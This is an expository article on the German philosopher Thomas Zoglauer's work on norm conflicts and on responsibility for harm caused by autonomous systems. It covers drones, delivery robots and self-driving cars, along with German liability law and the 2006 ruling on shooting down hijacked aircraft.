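# Thomas Zoglauer on responsibility and risk in autonomous technical systems

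## Zoglauer's work and the concepts it uses

Thomas Zoglauer (born 1960) is a German philosopher of technology and applied ethics who teaches at the Brandenburg University of Technology (BTU) in Cottbus. Much of his writing on ethics concerns situations in which every available choice may lead to someone's death, such as an overcrowded lifeboat or a runaway tram. In the 2010s he also wrote about machines that act without a human directing each step, including self-driving cars and armed drones. These machines raise the questions of who is responsible when one of them hurts someone, and how much danger their makers and users can justifiably impose on other people.

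### Career and writings

Before he turned to ethics, Zoglauer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Stuttgart and wrote a doctoral thesis (1991) criticising one school in the philosophy of science. According to his publisher's profile, frommann-holzboog's *Thomas Zoglauer*, he has worked at Cottbus since 1993 and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 1997. It dealt with norm conflicts, in which a person has two valid duties and cannot fulfil both. According to a library record, KrimDok's *Zoglauer, Thomas 1960-*, he has held the title of adjunct professor since 2006 and has also taught in grammar schools.

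Zoglauer's habilitation was published as a book, *Normenkonflikte*, in 1998. In it he analyses the logical structure of norm conflicts and compares procedures for solving them. His cases include Kant's ban on lying, the trials over the shootings at the Berlin Wall, and clashes of values in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about its use. He published a second book on conflicts, *Tödliche Konflikte* ("Deadly conflicts"), in 2007. BTU's list of his publications from 2009 to 2017 also includes an introduction to formal logic, an essay on the ontology of artefacts, and *Verbesserte Menschen* ("Improved humans"), a 2015 book with Karsten Weber.

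Two of Zoglauer's texts deal directly with autonomous systems. The first is a 2016 essay on how robotics, neural prostheses and cyborg technologies change our understanding of action and responsibility. The second is his book *Ethische Konflikte zwischen Leben und Tod* ("Ethical conflicts between life and death", 2017). Its ten chapters cover topics including torture, the shooting down of hijacked aircraft, euthanasia, war and terrorism, and the seventh, about twenty pages long, is on robot ethics. Both texts came out years before chatbots reached the general public, so the machines in them mostly have bodies. His later book *Constructed Truths* (2023) is about fake news and relativism about truth.

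### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a supermarket runs small delivery robots on the pavement. The manufacturer sends out a faulty software update overnight, and the next morning a robot fails to stop and breaks a pedestrian's ankle. The question "Who is responsible?" has at least three meanings, and they can have different answers.

Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. In this case, the robot, the update, the engineer who wrote the faulty code and the shop worker who sent the robot out all have it. The 2017 book's chapter on aircraft and trams ends with a section on causal responsibility, where the issue is whether someone who diverts a danger has thereby killed the person it hits.

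Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for the outcome. Say the engineer saw a failed braking test and released the update anyway; then the engineer is to blame. Now change one detail. Every test passed, and the fault shows up only when the sun is low and the pavement wet. The engineer's causal part is the same as before, but it is much less clear that anyone did wrong. (Perhaps somebody should have tested for low sun. That would be a separate charge, and someone would have to make it good.)

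Legal liability is a duty in law to pay for harm or to suffer punishment for it, and it does not always require fault. Many countries make a manufacturer compensate people injured by a defective product, even without proof of carelessness. So the pedestrian may well get money from the manufacturer in both versions of the story, even the one where nobody deserves blame. Conversely, a colleague who noticed the defect and kept quiet may deserve blame but owe the pedestrian nothing in law.

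The difference between the two engineers lies in two conditions that philosophers have attached to moral responsibility since Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen.

Zoglauer also applies foreseeability and avoidability to a case that has nothing to do with machines. In 1979 the IRA killed Lord Mountbatten by blowing up his boat, and the explosion also killed Paul Maxwell, the fifteen-year-old boat boy. In *Rezension*, a review of a book on terrorism by Marcel Baumann, Zoglauer (2017) denies that the bombers can excuse Maxwell's death as collateral damage. He argues that they must have known the boy would die and could have spared him by shooting Mountbatten instead.

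He also accepts that the conditions can be only partly met. Zoglauer (2013), in *Rezension*, reviews the philosopher Guntolf Herzberg's book on morality in extreme situations, which draws heavily on reports from concentration camps and gulags. He points out that even a strict ethics of duty has room for excuses. A starving or terrified prisoner may do something wrong and bear only part of the guilt, or none. Such an excuse reduces the blame for a wrong act, whereas a justification would make the act permissible.

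The conditions are awkward to apply to the supermarket. Its staff control whether the robot goes out, but not each swerve, and they may have no way of knowing how it will behave after an update. The more autonomous a machine is, the less its users seem to meet either condition, which gives rise to the worry about a "responsibility gap".

The word "autonomous" adds to the problem because it means different things for people and machines. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous person can step back from an impulse or an order, consider whether there is good reason to follow it, and act on the answer. An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a human directing each step. The delivery robot can find its own way round a parked van, but it cannot judge whether it should be delivering groceries at all. In *Die Entscheidung von Maschinen über Menschenleben*, a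 review of a book on rescue machines, the legal scholar Stephan Rixen calls talk of "autonomous" machines anthropomorphic and prefers "highly automated". He has a point, but the usage is established and does little harm as long as nobody infers from a machine's freedom of movement that it is a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and deserve blame or praise.

### What a norm conflict is

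Norm conflicts trouble philosophers because they lead to a contradiction when combined with two widely accepted principles. Let O(A) mean "one ought to do A", and suppose that O(A) and O(B) both hold but nobody could do both A and B. Many logicians accept that duties add up: if one ought to do A and ought to do B, then one ought to do both, or O(A and B). Most people also accept that "ought" implies "can". It follows that doing both A and B is possible, which contradicts the original supposition. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be false. Perhaps one of the duties was not a full duty, or duties do not always add up, or people sometimes ought to do what they cannot.

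In his 2013 review, Zoglauer discusses several of the available answers. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that duties such as keeping promises are *prima facie*, meaning that they bind unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. When two duties conflict, the agent weighs them and follows the weightier one. The other duty remains valid but is overridden, which removes the contradiction.

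In an example Cicero discussed, two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one of them. On Michael Walzer's model of "dirty hands", pushing the other sailor off is morally wrong but necessary for survival. Only non-moral reasons can justify it, and the survivor is left with a guilty conscience. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that some conflicts are symmetrical. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in a concentration camp must choose which of her children to give up, and no reason favours either choice.

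Herzberg argued that people in mortal danger cannot work from general rules and have to judge each case by its particular circumstances. Zoglauer calls this approach innovative and promising but raises several objections. Intuitions about single cases can be mistaken. Nobody can take in every feature of a situation, especially in a hurry, and this is much of the reason for having rules. Exceptions also spread, because when one person breaks a rule, others break it too.

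Zoglauer takes the last point further with the "ticking bomb", a scenario in which police could find a hidden bomb only by torturing a captured terrorist. He asks why mortal danger should not justify torture if it can justify sacrificing innocent people in a lifeboat. He objects that, under Herzberg's approach, an emergency could override any limit. He says he is not arguing for torture.

Zoglauer's own remedy is to write rules for the exceptions. He wants ethicists to state clearly when a person may break a rule and what that person may then do. Ordinary morality would then be detailed enough to cover extreme situations, and nobody would need a special morality for emergencies. Zoglauer is writing about people here, but his proposal would also suit anyone who programs a machine, since a programmer must settle at least some of the exceptions in advance.

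### Reflective equilibrium

To find the right exceptions, Zoglauer uses reflective equilibrium, a method he takes from the American philosopher John Rawls and introduces at the start of the last chapter of the 2017 book. It involves adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit. One starts with verdicts that seem secure and looks for a principle that would yield them. Where principle and verdict clash, one revises whichever has weaker support, then tries again with new cases. In the 2013 review Zoglauer insists that intuitions and rules carry equal weight. He considers applying a rule without regard to the particular case as bad as trusting intuition alone, and accepts only judgments that generalise.

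The tram cases that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous illustrate the method. Zoglauer gives the verdicts and the distinction between them in his review of Baumann; the steps in between are filled in here. Suppose we start with the principle that one must never do anything that will kill an innocent person. A tram's brakes fail on a slope and it is about to run over five people. Someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Zoglauer says every reasonable person would turn it. The principle is therefore too strict as it stands.

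A second principle is to do whatever leaves the fewest people dead. This works for the side track, but not for a case in which a heavy man is standing on a bridge over the line and his body would stop the tram. Pushing him off would also save five people at the cost of one, yet Zoglauer assumes that people would refuse to do it, so the principle permits too much. A third principle fits both verdicts. It says that one may turn a danger away from many people even though one foresees that it will kill somebody else, but one may not kill a person as the means of saving others. This is the kind of exception Zoglauer wants, one with its limits specified.

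It still needs testing on further cases, and one of Zoglauer's own is a problem for it. He likens Paul Maxwell to the man on the bridge, on the grounds that the bombers wanted the boy's death as a means to their end. Yet he also says that they could have killed Mountbatten without harming Maxwell. If their aim was to kill Mountbatten, the boy's death contributed nothing to it and looks more like a side effect. The comparison works only if they aimed to spread terror by killing civilians, which Zoglauer does consider typical of terrorists. It is safer to blame the bombers because the death was foreseeable and avoidable, since that requires no such assumption about motive.

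A principle that fits a handful of tram cases is only in local equilibrium. The chapter then turns to global equilibrium, in which the principle must also fit everything else a person believes about killing and rescue, including in war and hospitals, and perhaps also general theories about what persons are and what morality is for. Local and global equilibrium probably correspond to what English-speaking philosophers call "narrow" and "wide" equilibrium. Zoglauer's comparison of the lifeboat with the torture cell is a check for global equilibrium, although he does not call it one. The chapter next discusses coherence, which requires beliefs to support one another as well as be free of contradiction.

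Even a perfectly coherent system raises the problem of relativism, because two societies that start from different intuitions might reach conflicting equilibria. The chapter ends with minimal morality, the idea of a small core of norms that hold for everyone. Zoglauer (2006) had examined Walzer's version of this idea years earlier in *Rezension*, a review of a book by Wulf Kellerwessel. He describes the core as containing basic principles of justice and elementary human rights. It is too thin to guide the whole of life, so each culture fills in the rest in its own way, and disagreement about what lies beyond the core never ends.

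Zoglauer agrees with Kellerwessel that the main weakness of Walzer's theory is that it goes from values people in fact share to the conclusion that everyone ought to respect them. Agreement on a norm does not make it valid. Kellerwessel prefers the discourse ethics of Karl-Otto Apel, who grounded norms in what anyone who argues seriously must already presuppose. Zoglauer doubts that this works in practice, because a fanatic who will not listen does not care what argument presupposes.

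That weakness bears on a standard objection to reflective equilibrium, that the method may only make prejudices consistent. Before defending the method in *Der richtige Weg ist kein Spaziergang*, Beisbart reports that some critics think intuition is the wrong place to begin. The tram cases give these critics some support. Thomson herself concluded in 2008 that a bystander is not permitted to turn the tram after all, so the verdict that Zoglauer attributes to every reasonable person is disputed among those who have studied it longest.

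Zoglauer's 2013 review suggests a reply, which is that rules check intuitions and a judgment that holds for only one case must be given up. This rules out judgments based on favouritism or panic, but not a prejudice that is itself general, since "members of that group count for less" can be applied to any number of cases without contradiction. Nor can he appeal to wide agreement, because in the same review he observes that many citizens, especially in the United States, consider torture a legitimate way to prevent attacks, and he denies that their consent makes it right. Global equilibrium helps somewhat, since a prejudice must then be consistent with other convictions, such as the equal worth of every human life. But that conviction would need a justification that does not depend on how many people share it, and in 2006 Zoglauer found none in Walzer's minimal morality.

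## Whether machines can be responsible, and who answers if they cannot

In the robot-ethics chapter of his 2017 book, Zoglauer asks whether robots can act morally, then discusses robot laws, drones and "killer robots", and ends with the responsibility gap. The gap depends on the answer to that first question, because it can arise only if the machine is not itself to blame for the harm it causes. If a machine could deserve blame, nobody would have to find a human to answer for the harm.

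### Moral behaviour and moral agency

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner makes no distinction between sucking up a ladybird and steering round it, but Misselhorn (2019), in *Roboterethik*, describes a prototype based on the Roomba that spares insects and has an optional "kill button" for spiders. The prototype's behaviour is better for the ladybird, but it doesn't follow that the machine deserves praise.

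The German philosopher Misselhorn gives four conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must act of its own free will, and the outcome must depend on its contribution. It must also intend or at least accept the outcome, and know the consequences or be able to discover them with reasonable effort. A vacuum cleaner contributes to a beetle's death, but it has no free will, and it is doubtful that it intends or knows anything. She concludes that people can delegate decisions to machines, but not responsibility.

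Philosophers disagree about what free will is and whether people have it, so it is an awkward basis for deciding whether machines can be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) relies on a simpler condition, that blame and punishment make sense only for a being they can affect. The capacity to feel is not enough for responsibility, since a dog can feel a scolding but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase. But blame cannot affect something that feels nothing, and present machines lack the capacity to feel.

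The same chapter uses a thought experiment to consider whether a later machine could feel pain. A scientist replaces a person's cells with microchips, step by step over a month. The chips send the same signals as the neurons did and produce the same sensations. If the person can still feel pain at the end, silicon is no barrier to pain. But the thought experiment assumes that the sensations survive, which a sceptic would deny. Even if they do, this shows only that a copy of a human nervous system can feel pain, and a delivery robot is not such a copy. The chapter claims only that it would be short-sighted to dismiss the possibility of machines feeling pain.

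Whether a robot can act morally is also a separate question from whether people owe it any consideration. Loh points out in *Roboterethik* that people already ascribe value to landscapes, animals, houses and cars, so a robot that is not a moral agent could still have a place in ethics.

Karsten Weber, who wrote *Verbesserte Menschen* with Zoglauer, is more dismissive of machine ethics as a whole. In his contribution to *Maschinenethik*, a collection edited by Rath, Krotz and Karmasin (2019), he describes autonomy and morality as things people ascribe, and in the subtitle he calls machine ethics senseless in both concept and content. For example, people may say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, which helps them predict what it will do but doesn't give it wants. If a robot's autonomy is also merely ascribed, moral demands can only be addressed to the people who build and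 use it. But people ascribe autonomy to one another too, so anyone who argues this way needs a reason why the ascription is right for a neighbour and wrong for a robot. That reason will probably be one of the conditions above.

Weber's verdict on whether machine ethics has a future should not be attributed to Zoglauer. Weber's *Publikationsliste* lists a 2018 handbook chapter, "Maschinenethik und Technikethik", under both names, but co-writing a comparison of machine ethics and the ethics of technology does not show that they agree on that question.

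### Robot laws

A machine that deserves no blame still needs rules for its behaviour. The best-known robot laws come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Asimov's ranking settles conflicts *between* the laws, at least in theory. (In the story, a robot is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, so the order and the drive balance each other and the robot runs in circles.) The ranking can't settle a conflict *within* the first law, which forbids a robot both to injure a person and to let one come to harm by doing nothing. A robot at the points in front of Zoglauer's runaway tram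 would face such a conflict, which is a norm conflict in the strict sense, because it would injure one person if it turned the tram and let five come to harm if it didn't.

One could also rank the two duties, but neither order fits both tram cases. If the duty not to injure comes first, the robot never turns the tram, and if the duty to prevent harm comes first, it turns the tram but also pushes the heavy man off the bridge. The robot would need one of the limited exceptions that Zoglauer wants ethicists to write for people.

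The word "harm" in Asimov's first law is also hard to apply. Misselhorn gives the example of a care robot that has to remind a patient to take medicine. If it nags, it interferes with the patient's self-determination, but if it gives up, it may damage the patient's health. A ban on harm doesn't settle how often the robot should ask. An armed robot has to break the first law to be of any use. Its designers would need to build in the law of war instead, including the distinction between combatants and civilians, which takes much more judgment than counting people on a trolley track.

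### Action shared between a person and a device

The person and the machine have been separate so far, but with a neural prosthesis they produce a single movement together. Zoglauer's 2016 essay covers such devices, among other topics. The subject was not new to him, since BTU also lists his 2009 essay on the technological transformation of the brain and a 2010 essay on whether freedom and moral autonomy are an illusion.

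In an invented case, a paralysed woman controls a robotic arm through electrodes in her brain. Software called a decoder, trained on her earlier brain signals, estimates which movement she wants. As she passes a visitor a cup of hot tea, the visitor gets scalded.

If she was angry and meant to tip the cup, the arm is a tool and she is as much to blame as someone who did it with a natural arm. If she meant to hold the cup steady and a decoder error moved the arm, the movement is more like a muscle spasm, and the people who trained the decoder may bear some responsibility.

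Now suppose she felt a flash of anger that she would never have acted on, and the decoder turned it into a movement before she could suppress it. The impulse was hers, but blaming her for the scald would come close to blaming her for a thought, because the device gave her no chance to stop herself.

A designer could restore that moment by making the arm wait for a second signal, which would also make it slower. If the woman switched the delay off, knowing that the arm sometimes moved too soon, she would bear some responsibility. Although she had no control when the tea spilled, she did earlier, when she could foresee what might happen. Philosophers call this "tracing", and much of the dispute about the responsibility gap is about how far tracing can be applied.

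### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias presented the responsibility gap in a 2004 article about learning machines. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). (Misselhorn credits the term to Sparrow, but it is already in Matthias's title.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
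2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack control over what it does and cannot foresee it.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, no one is morally responsible.

Learning matters because it makes a machine's behavior depend less directly on what its programmers wrote. Misselhorn's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the basic rules of the board game Go and found its strategies by playing against itself. Its makers could not have predicted its individual moves.

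The conclusion is that nobody is responsible in a true responsibility gap, which is a stronger claim than that culprits are hard to find. When someone treads in chewing gum, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* observes, someone is guilty, even if nobody will ever identify them. The chapter also discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Many people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out each one's share.

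Sparrow also held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He concluded that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for what it does. In Misselhorn's account of his argument, the responsibility gap arises when nobody programmed the weapon to break the rules of war, nobody could foresee that it would, and nobody could control it after launch.

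### A test case: the drone and the tractor

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a road and attack armoured vehicles. Its recognition software was trained on thousands of images. While out of radio contact, the drone classifies a tractor with a metal trailer as a troop carrier and kills the family of four on board. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a United Nations report on Libya, according to which a Kargu-2 drone may already have attacked retreating soldiers without any data link to an operator.

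The premise about makers and operators is weaker than it first looks, because people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Nobody foresaw that this drone would hit this tractor, and nobody could stop it once contact was lost. But the officer who launched it knew that it would pick targets alone and that such software makes mistakes. If one attack in a thousand hits civilians and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error over 2,000 attacks is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Whoever approves the campaign can therefore foresee that it will very probably kill civilians, even though each attack will very probably go as planned and no one can predict who the victims will be.

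According to this reply, people are responsible for the decision to deploy. This fits the test of foreseeability and avoidability that Zoglauer applied to the Mountbatten bombing. The test does not automatically extend to a drone, because the bombers planted the bomb themselves and knew who was on the boat. Still, an officer who could have waited for someone to look at the tractor cannot easily plead ignorance.

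A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that foreseeing a risk is not the same as foreseeing a death. Generals also know that some of their human soldiers will shoot the wrong people, and we don't blame them for every case. That's true, but it doesn't show that autonomy creates a gap. If launching the drone was an unjustified risk, the officer is to blame for taking it. If the risk was justified and everyone took proper care, the deaths are a terrible accident, as they might be when a well-aimed shell falls short. Autonomy leaves a gap of its own only where the kind of error was unforeseeable, and that claim is harder to defend after a few years of drones misclassifying tractors.

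Military writers distinguish systems in which a human makes every decision ("in the loop"), systems that a human watches and can interrupt ("on the loop"), and systems that no one can interrupt ("out of the loop"). Misselhorn doubts that watching is enough, because people can't stay alert for hours and then decide within seconds. The operator may also see only the information the system supplies, and may reasonably trust the system over their own doubts because it has passed so many quality checks. She thinks it unfair to hold someone fully responsible for pressing a button when much of the responsibility, perhaps most, belongs to the programmers.

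Her point counts against blaming the operator, but it is weaker support for a responsibility gap, because someone who had time to think designed a job that no human being could do properly. Zoglauer's view that an excuse may reduce guilt without removing it fits the operator's case. Perhaps the operator deserves a little blame for missing a warning, and whoever set up the screen and the shift deserves more.

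In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener disputes the premise that responsibility requires control and foresight. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that the driver is "strictly answerable". Because he caused the kind of harm he had a duty to guard against, the parents may demand an explanation and he owes them one, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

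On this account the drone produces a surplus of responsibility. The engineers, the testers, the officials who certified the software and the officer who launched the drone all had duties to guard against such deaths, and each of them who helped cause the deaths must answer to the relatives. That answerability is valuable, but the original argument was about blame. Someone could accept everything Kiener writes about the lorry driver and still hold that nobody is to blame for the deaths. Kiener does not claim that his argument is conclusive, and he concedes that having so many answerable people causes problems in practice. The officer can point to the certificate, the certifier to the tests and the tester to the training images.

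The remaining reply is that a responsibility gap may exist without doing harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* first argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, then defends a version of this reply as a fallback. We already live with deaths for which no one is to blame, such as when a driver with no history of illness has a heart attack at the wheel. The philosopher John Danaher (2022) even welcomes some gaps, arguing that certain choices are tragic whichever way they go and that a machine can spare people the burden of making them.

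This is hard to accept as a general policy in the drone case, because an army that expects no one to be blamed has less reason to test its software on tractors. A responsibility gap is tolerable when it is rare and someone still has a strong motive to prevent the next death. There is no gap when commanders use machines in order to escape blame, because they are already blameworthy for doing so.

If that is right, Sparrow's argument fails against most autonomous weapons, because someone can usually answer for launching them. Misselhorn's objection to these weapons doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. She argues that war permits soldiers to kill but never morally obliges them to, so a human should decide each time whether to use that permission against a particular person. This would apply even to a drone that never made a mistake. The argument's weakness is that gunners who shell a position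 don't choose particular people either, so it may also imply that much ordinary warfare is wrong.

### Payment without blame

The law can compensate victims without settling who was to blame. Since 1909, German road traffic law has required the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it at their own expense, to pay when its operation injures someone, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

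Germany kept this rule when it passed its autonomous driving act in 2021, which allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. If a driverless shuttle knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can claim against the keeper without showing that anyone was careless. The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure, such as a freak natural event, and a software fault does not qualify. When an automated or autonomous driving function was in use, the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit. Compulsory insurance covers the claim, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

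The act also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Unlike in the watching job that Misselhorn criticises, the supervisor need not follow the road continuously, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the limits of its abilities. A supervisor who ignores a warning can be liable under the general law of negligence, and the keeper must insure against that too. But an injured person has to prove that the supervisor was at fault, whereas the driver of an ordinary car is presumed to be at fault unless they prove otherwise. This difference will seldom matter to the cyclist, because the keeper is liable anyway.

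Claims against manufacturers fall under product liability. The European Union's new directive, adopted in 2024, replaces one from 1985. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill to replace Germany's 1989 product liability act.

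Under the directive, an injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. They must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it was defective. A manufacturer therefore can't defend itself just by saying that the machine taught itself the dangerous behaviour, even though such learning was supposed to create the responsibility gap.

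Foreseeability still matters in one defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so it is much harder to meet than showing that the firm's own engineers did not foresee the defect.

Neither scheme was designed for the family on the tractor. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and it killed many civilians. Germany made voluntary payments to families, but in 2016 its Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation, even though a human had given the order. The court held that the law on state liability did not cover the armed forces' operations abroad.

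## Weighing lives, acceptable risk and precaution

Ten years before the Kunduz judgment, another German court hearing a case about hijacked airliners had to decide whether the state may knowingly kill innocent people to save others. Zoglauer discusses this case in the second chapter of his 2017 book, trams and shipwrecks in the next two, and self-driving cars at the start of the chapter on robot ethics. In all these emergencies, someone could prevent several deaths by causing another. But engineers have to decide months or years in advance how a self-driving car will respond, when nobody knows who will be in the road.

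### The hijacked aircraft

Germany passed its Aviation Security Act in January 2005 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14 let the air force push a plane off course, force it to land or fire warning shots. The defence minister could order the air force to shoot the plane down if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it against people's lives and nothing else could stop it. *Ethische Aspekte beim Einsatz autonomer Fahrzeuge* (Rogetzer, 2024), a Vienna master's thesis that draws on Zoglauer's book, reproduces the section.

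Several frequent flyers complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the act left the value of their lives to the minister's discretion. On 15 February 2006 the court struck down the power to shoot. One reason was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an operation, a restriction the court relaxed in 2012. The more fundamental reason was that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

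The court also rejected several replies to this argument. It held that the constitution protects a life however short it will be, even if the passengers may have only minutes to live. People do not accept this fate by boarding a plane, and calling them "part of the weapon" already treats them as things. The judges added that officials on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening in the cabin. The objection from dignity would not apply if only the attackers were aboard, because they would be answering for a danger they had created.

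The court did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. The pilot might have an excuse even without a justification. In 1951 the jurist Hans Welzel imagined a runaway goods wagon that was about to hit a full passenger train. A railway official switched it onto a siding, where it killed three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. In a similar case that Rogetzer quotes, the act has no justification, because the law does not allow anyone to weigh lives against each other. The statutory excuse does not apply there either, because it covers only people who rescue themselves or someone close to them. Many jurists accept an unwritten excuse for such conflicts of conscience, but some deny that it exists.

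Someone who does wrong under terrible pressure may be excused. Kant wrote that no criminal law could deter a shipwrecked man from pushing another off a plank, since drowning is certain and punishment is not. He concluded that the law cannot punish the man, even though what he does is wrong. A programmer who writes the rule for a car is not under that pressure, and so can't use the excuse a panicking driver would have and needs to justify the rule.

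### From the aircraft to the tram

The ruling is hard to reconcile with Zoglauer's statement that every reasonable person would turn the tram. Rogetzer suspects that the Constitutional Court would condemn turning it for the same reason it condemned the shooting, and refers readers to Zoglauer's chapter on trams. He also mentions a possible solution, that the person at the points is not the state. This distinction might reconcile the ruling with turning the tram, but it would help less with cars, because the state sets the rules for their software and approves it.

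Zoglauer's third chapter examines several principles that might separate the cases. The principle of not harming usually takes priority over the duty to help. Foot illustrated this with a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide and finds a man trapped on the road. The driver may not run him over, even to save five. (Zoglauer has a section called "A rescue drive with obstacles", which probably deals with a case like this.)

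A self-driving car whose brakes have failed is in a different position, because the car is the danger. If it goes straight it hits five people, and if it swerves it hits one, so it does harm either way. Foot holds that the driver of a runaway tram, who faces the same choice, should steer towards the one person. The legal philosopher Ivo Coca-Vila disagrees. In a case that Rogetzer reports, ten young people are in the car's path and an elderly cyclist is beside it. Coca-Vila holds that the car must stay on course and hit the ten, because the cyclist has nothing to do with the situation.

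Part of the dispute is whether staying on course counts as doing something. It may not when a driver freezes at the wheel. But when software has compared both paths and selected the straight one, staying on course is much harder to describe as letting things happen. Coca-Vila's argument doesn't need that description, however. The ten are already in danger and the cyclist isn't, and he could say that their greater number doesn't oblige her to take on that danger for them.

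The principle of averting danger supports the other side. It allows someone to deflect an existing threat but not to create a new one. This would permit turning the tram and forbid firing a missile at the airliner, and Zoglauer would need both results if he accepts the ruling and his own verdict on the tram. Oddly, though, the principle would then permit killing a worker who was safe and forbid killing passengers who were about to die.

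The principle of double effect can't explain the ruling either. It permits an act with a bad side effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, a fighter pilot shoots down an airliner with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a football stadium, and the prosecutor accuses him of using the passengers as a means. Rogetzer objects that they were more of an obstacle, which is right, because destroying an empty plane would have saved the stadium just as well. So double effect would probably permit shooting down the plane, which the court forbids, and it would also let the car swerve, because the cyclist's death is not the means of saving the ten.

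Zoglauer's fourth chapter discusses the "community of danger", a group of people who face the same threat and cannot all survive. The standard example is an overfull lifeboat. In his book on extreme situations, Herzberg wants to save as many people as possible, and allows those in the boat to kill someone if they all agree to draw lots. Zoglauer concedes that sacrificing someone in a lifeboat seems unavoidable, but complains that Herzberg never makes clear how far a group may go to save itself.

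On the road, the people in two cars about to collide form such a community. A cyclist beside them joins it only if one of the cars swerves towards her. A rule built on this idea could allow a choice among those already in danger but forbid them to save themselves by endangering an outsider. Its weakness is that almost everyone nearby in real traffic is in some danger, so membership depends on how much danger is required.

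### What follows for the car

According to Rogetzer, Zoglauer denies that there can be a duty to sacrifice oneself but accepts a right to do so. If that is correct, it is difficult to defend a car that drives its passenger into a wall to save others without the passenger's consent. The buyer's consent would not be enough, because the passenger may be a taxi customer or a child.

A person who has no duty to die for others may still have a duty not to kill them, so it does not follow that a car may protect its passenger regardless of the harm to others. In 2016 a Mercedes manager suggested that the company's self-driving cars would protect their occupants first. After an outcry, the company declared that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives. Zoglauer's distinction between a right and a duty would not have settled that dispute.

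In the book's introduction, he writes that ethics can at best offer rules of thumb, that nobody will ever devise a system of norms free of conflict, and that no one comes out of a norm conflict with clean hands. This is compatible with his earlier call for clearly stated exceptions as long as people apply them, because people who follow a clear rule can still notice when it fits badly, and a car cannot. Zoglauer does not offer a rule for unavoidable collisions.

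### When deaths are only probable

In the tram cases, we know who will die, whereas a car's software can only estimate this. Patrick Lin (2015) shows how much this matters in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter of the collection *Autonomes Fahren*. A self-driving car is carrying its owner along a narrow cliff road when a school bus with 28 children and a driver comes round the bend, partly in the wrong lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and certainly kill its owner.

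If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of dying in the crash, the expected number of deaths is *n* × *p*. For 30 people with a one-in-three chance each, that is 30 × 1/3 = 10 expected deaths, compared with one for the cliff. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would choose the cliff whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 30.

If a car with one person in it takes the place of the bus, the expected number of deaths in a crash is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. This is lower than the one death at the cliff, so the car should stay on the road, as it should whenever the average chance of death is below one in two. The 0.67 is an average over many such crashes. If the two people's chances are independent, both survive in four crashes out of nine, one dies in another four, and both die in the ninth, which is a worse outcome than the cliff.

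Lin doesn't conclude that cars should carry out this calculation. He says a driver who chooses the cliff may be noble, but the case is very different when a machine makes the choice and its owner never knew it could. He wants manufacturers to discuss such features with the public beforehand. At least for owners who travel alone, this fits Zoglauer's view that self-sacrifice is a right.

### Fewer deaths or fair risks

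The number of expected deaths doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose each person has only a 5% chance of dying in the bus crash. The crash then has 1.5 expected deaths, so the calculation still favours the cliff. But the owner's risk would rise from 5% to 100%, while each of the other 29 people would avoid only a 5% risk.

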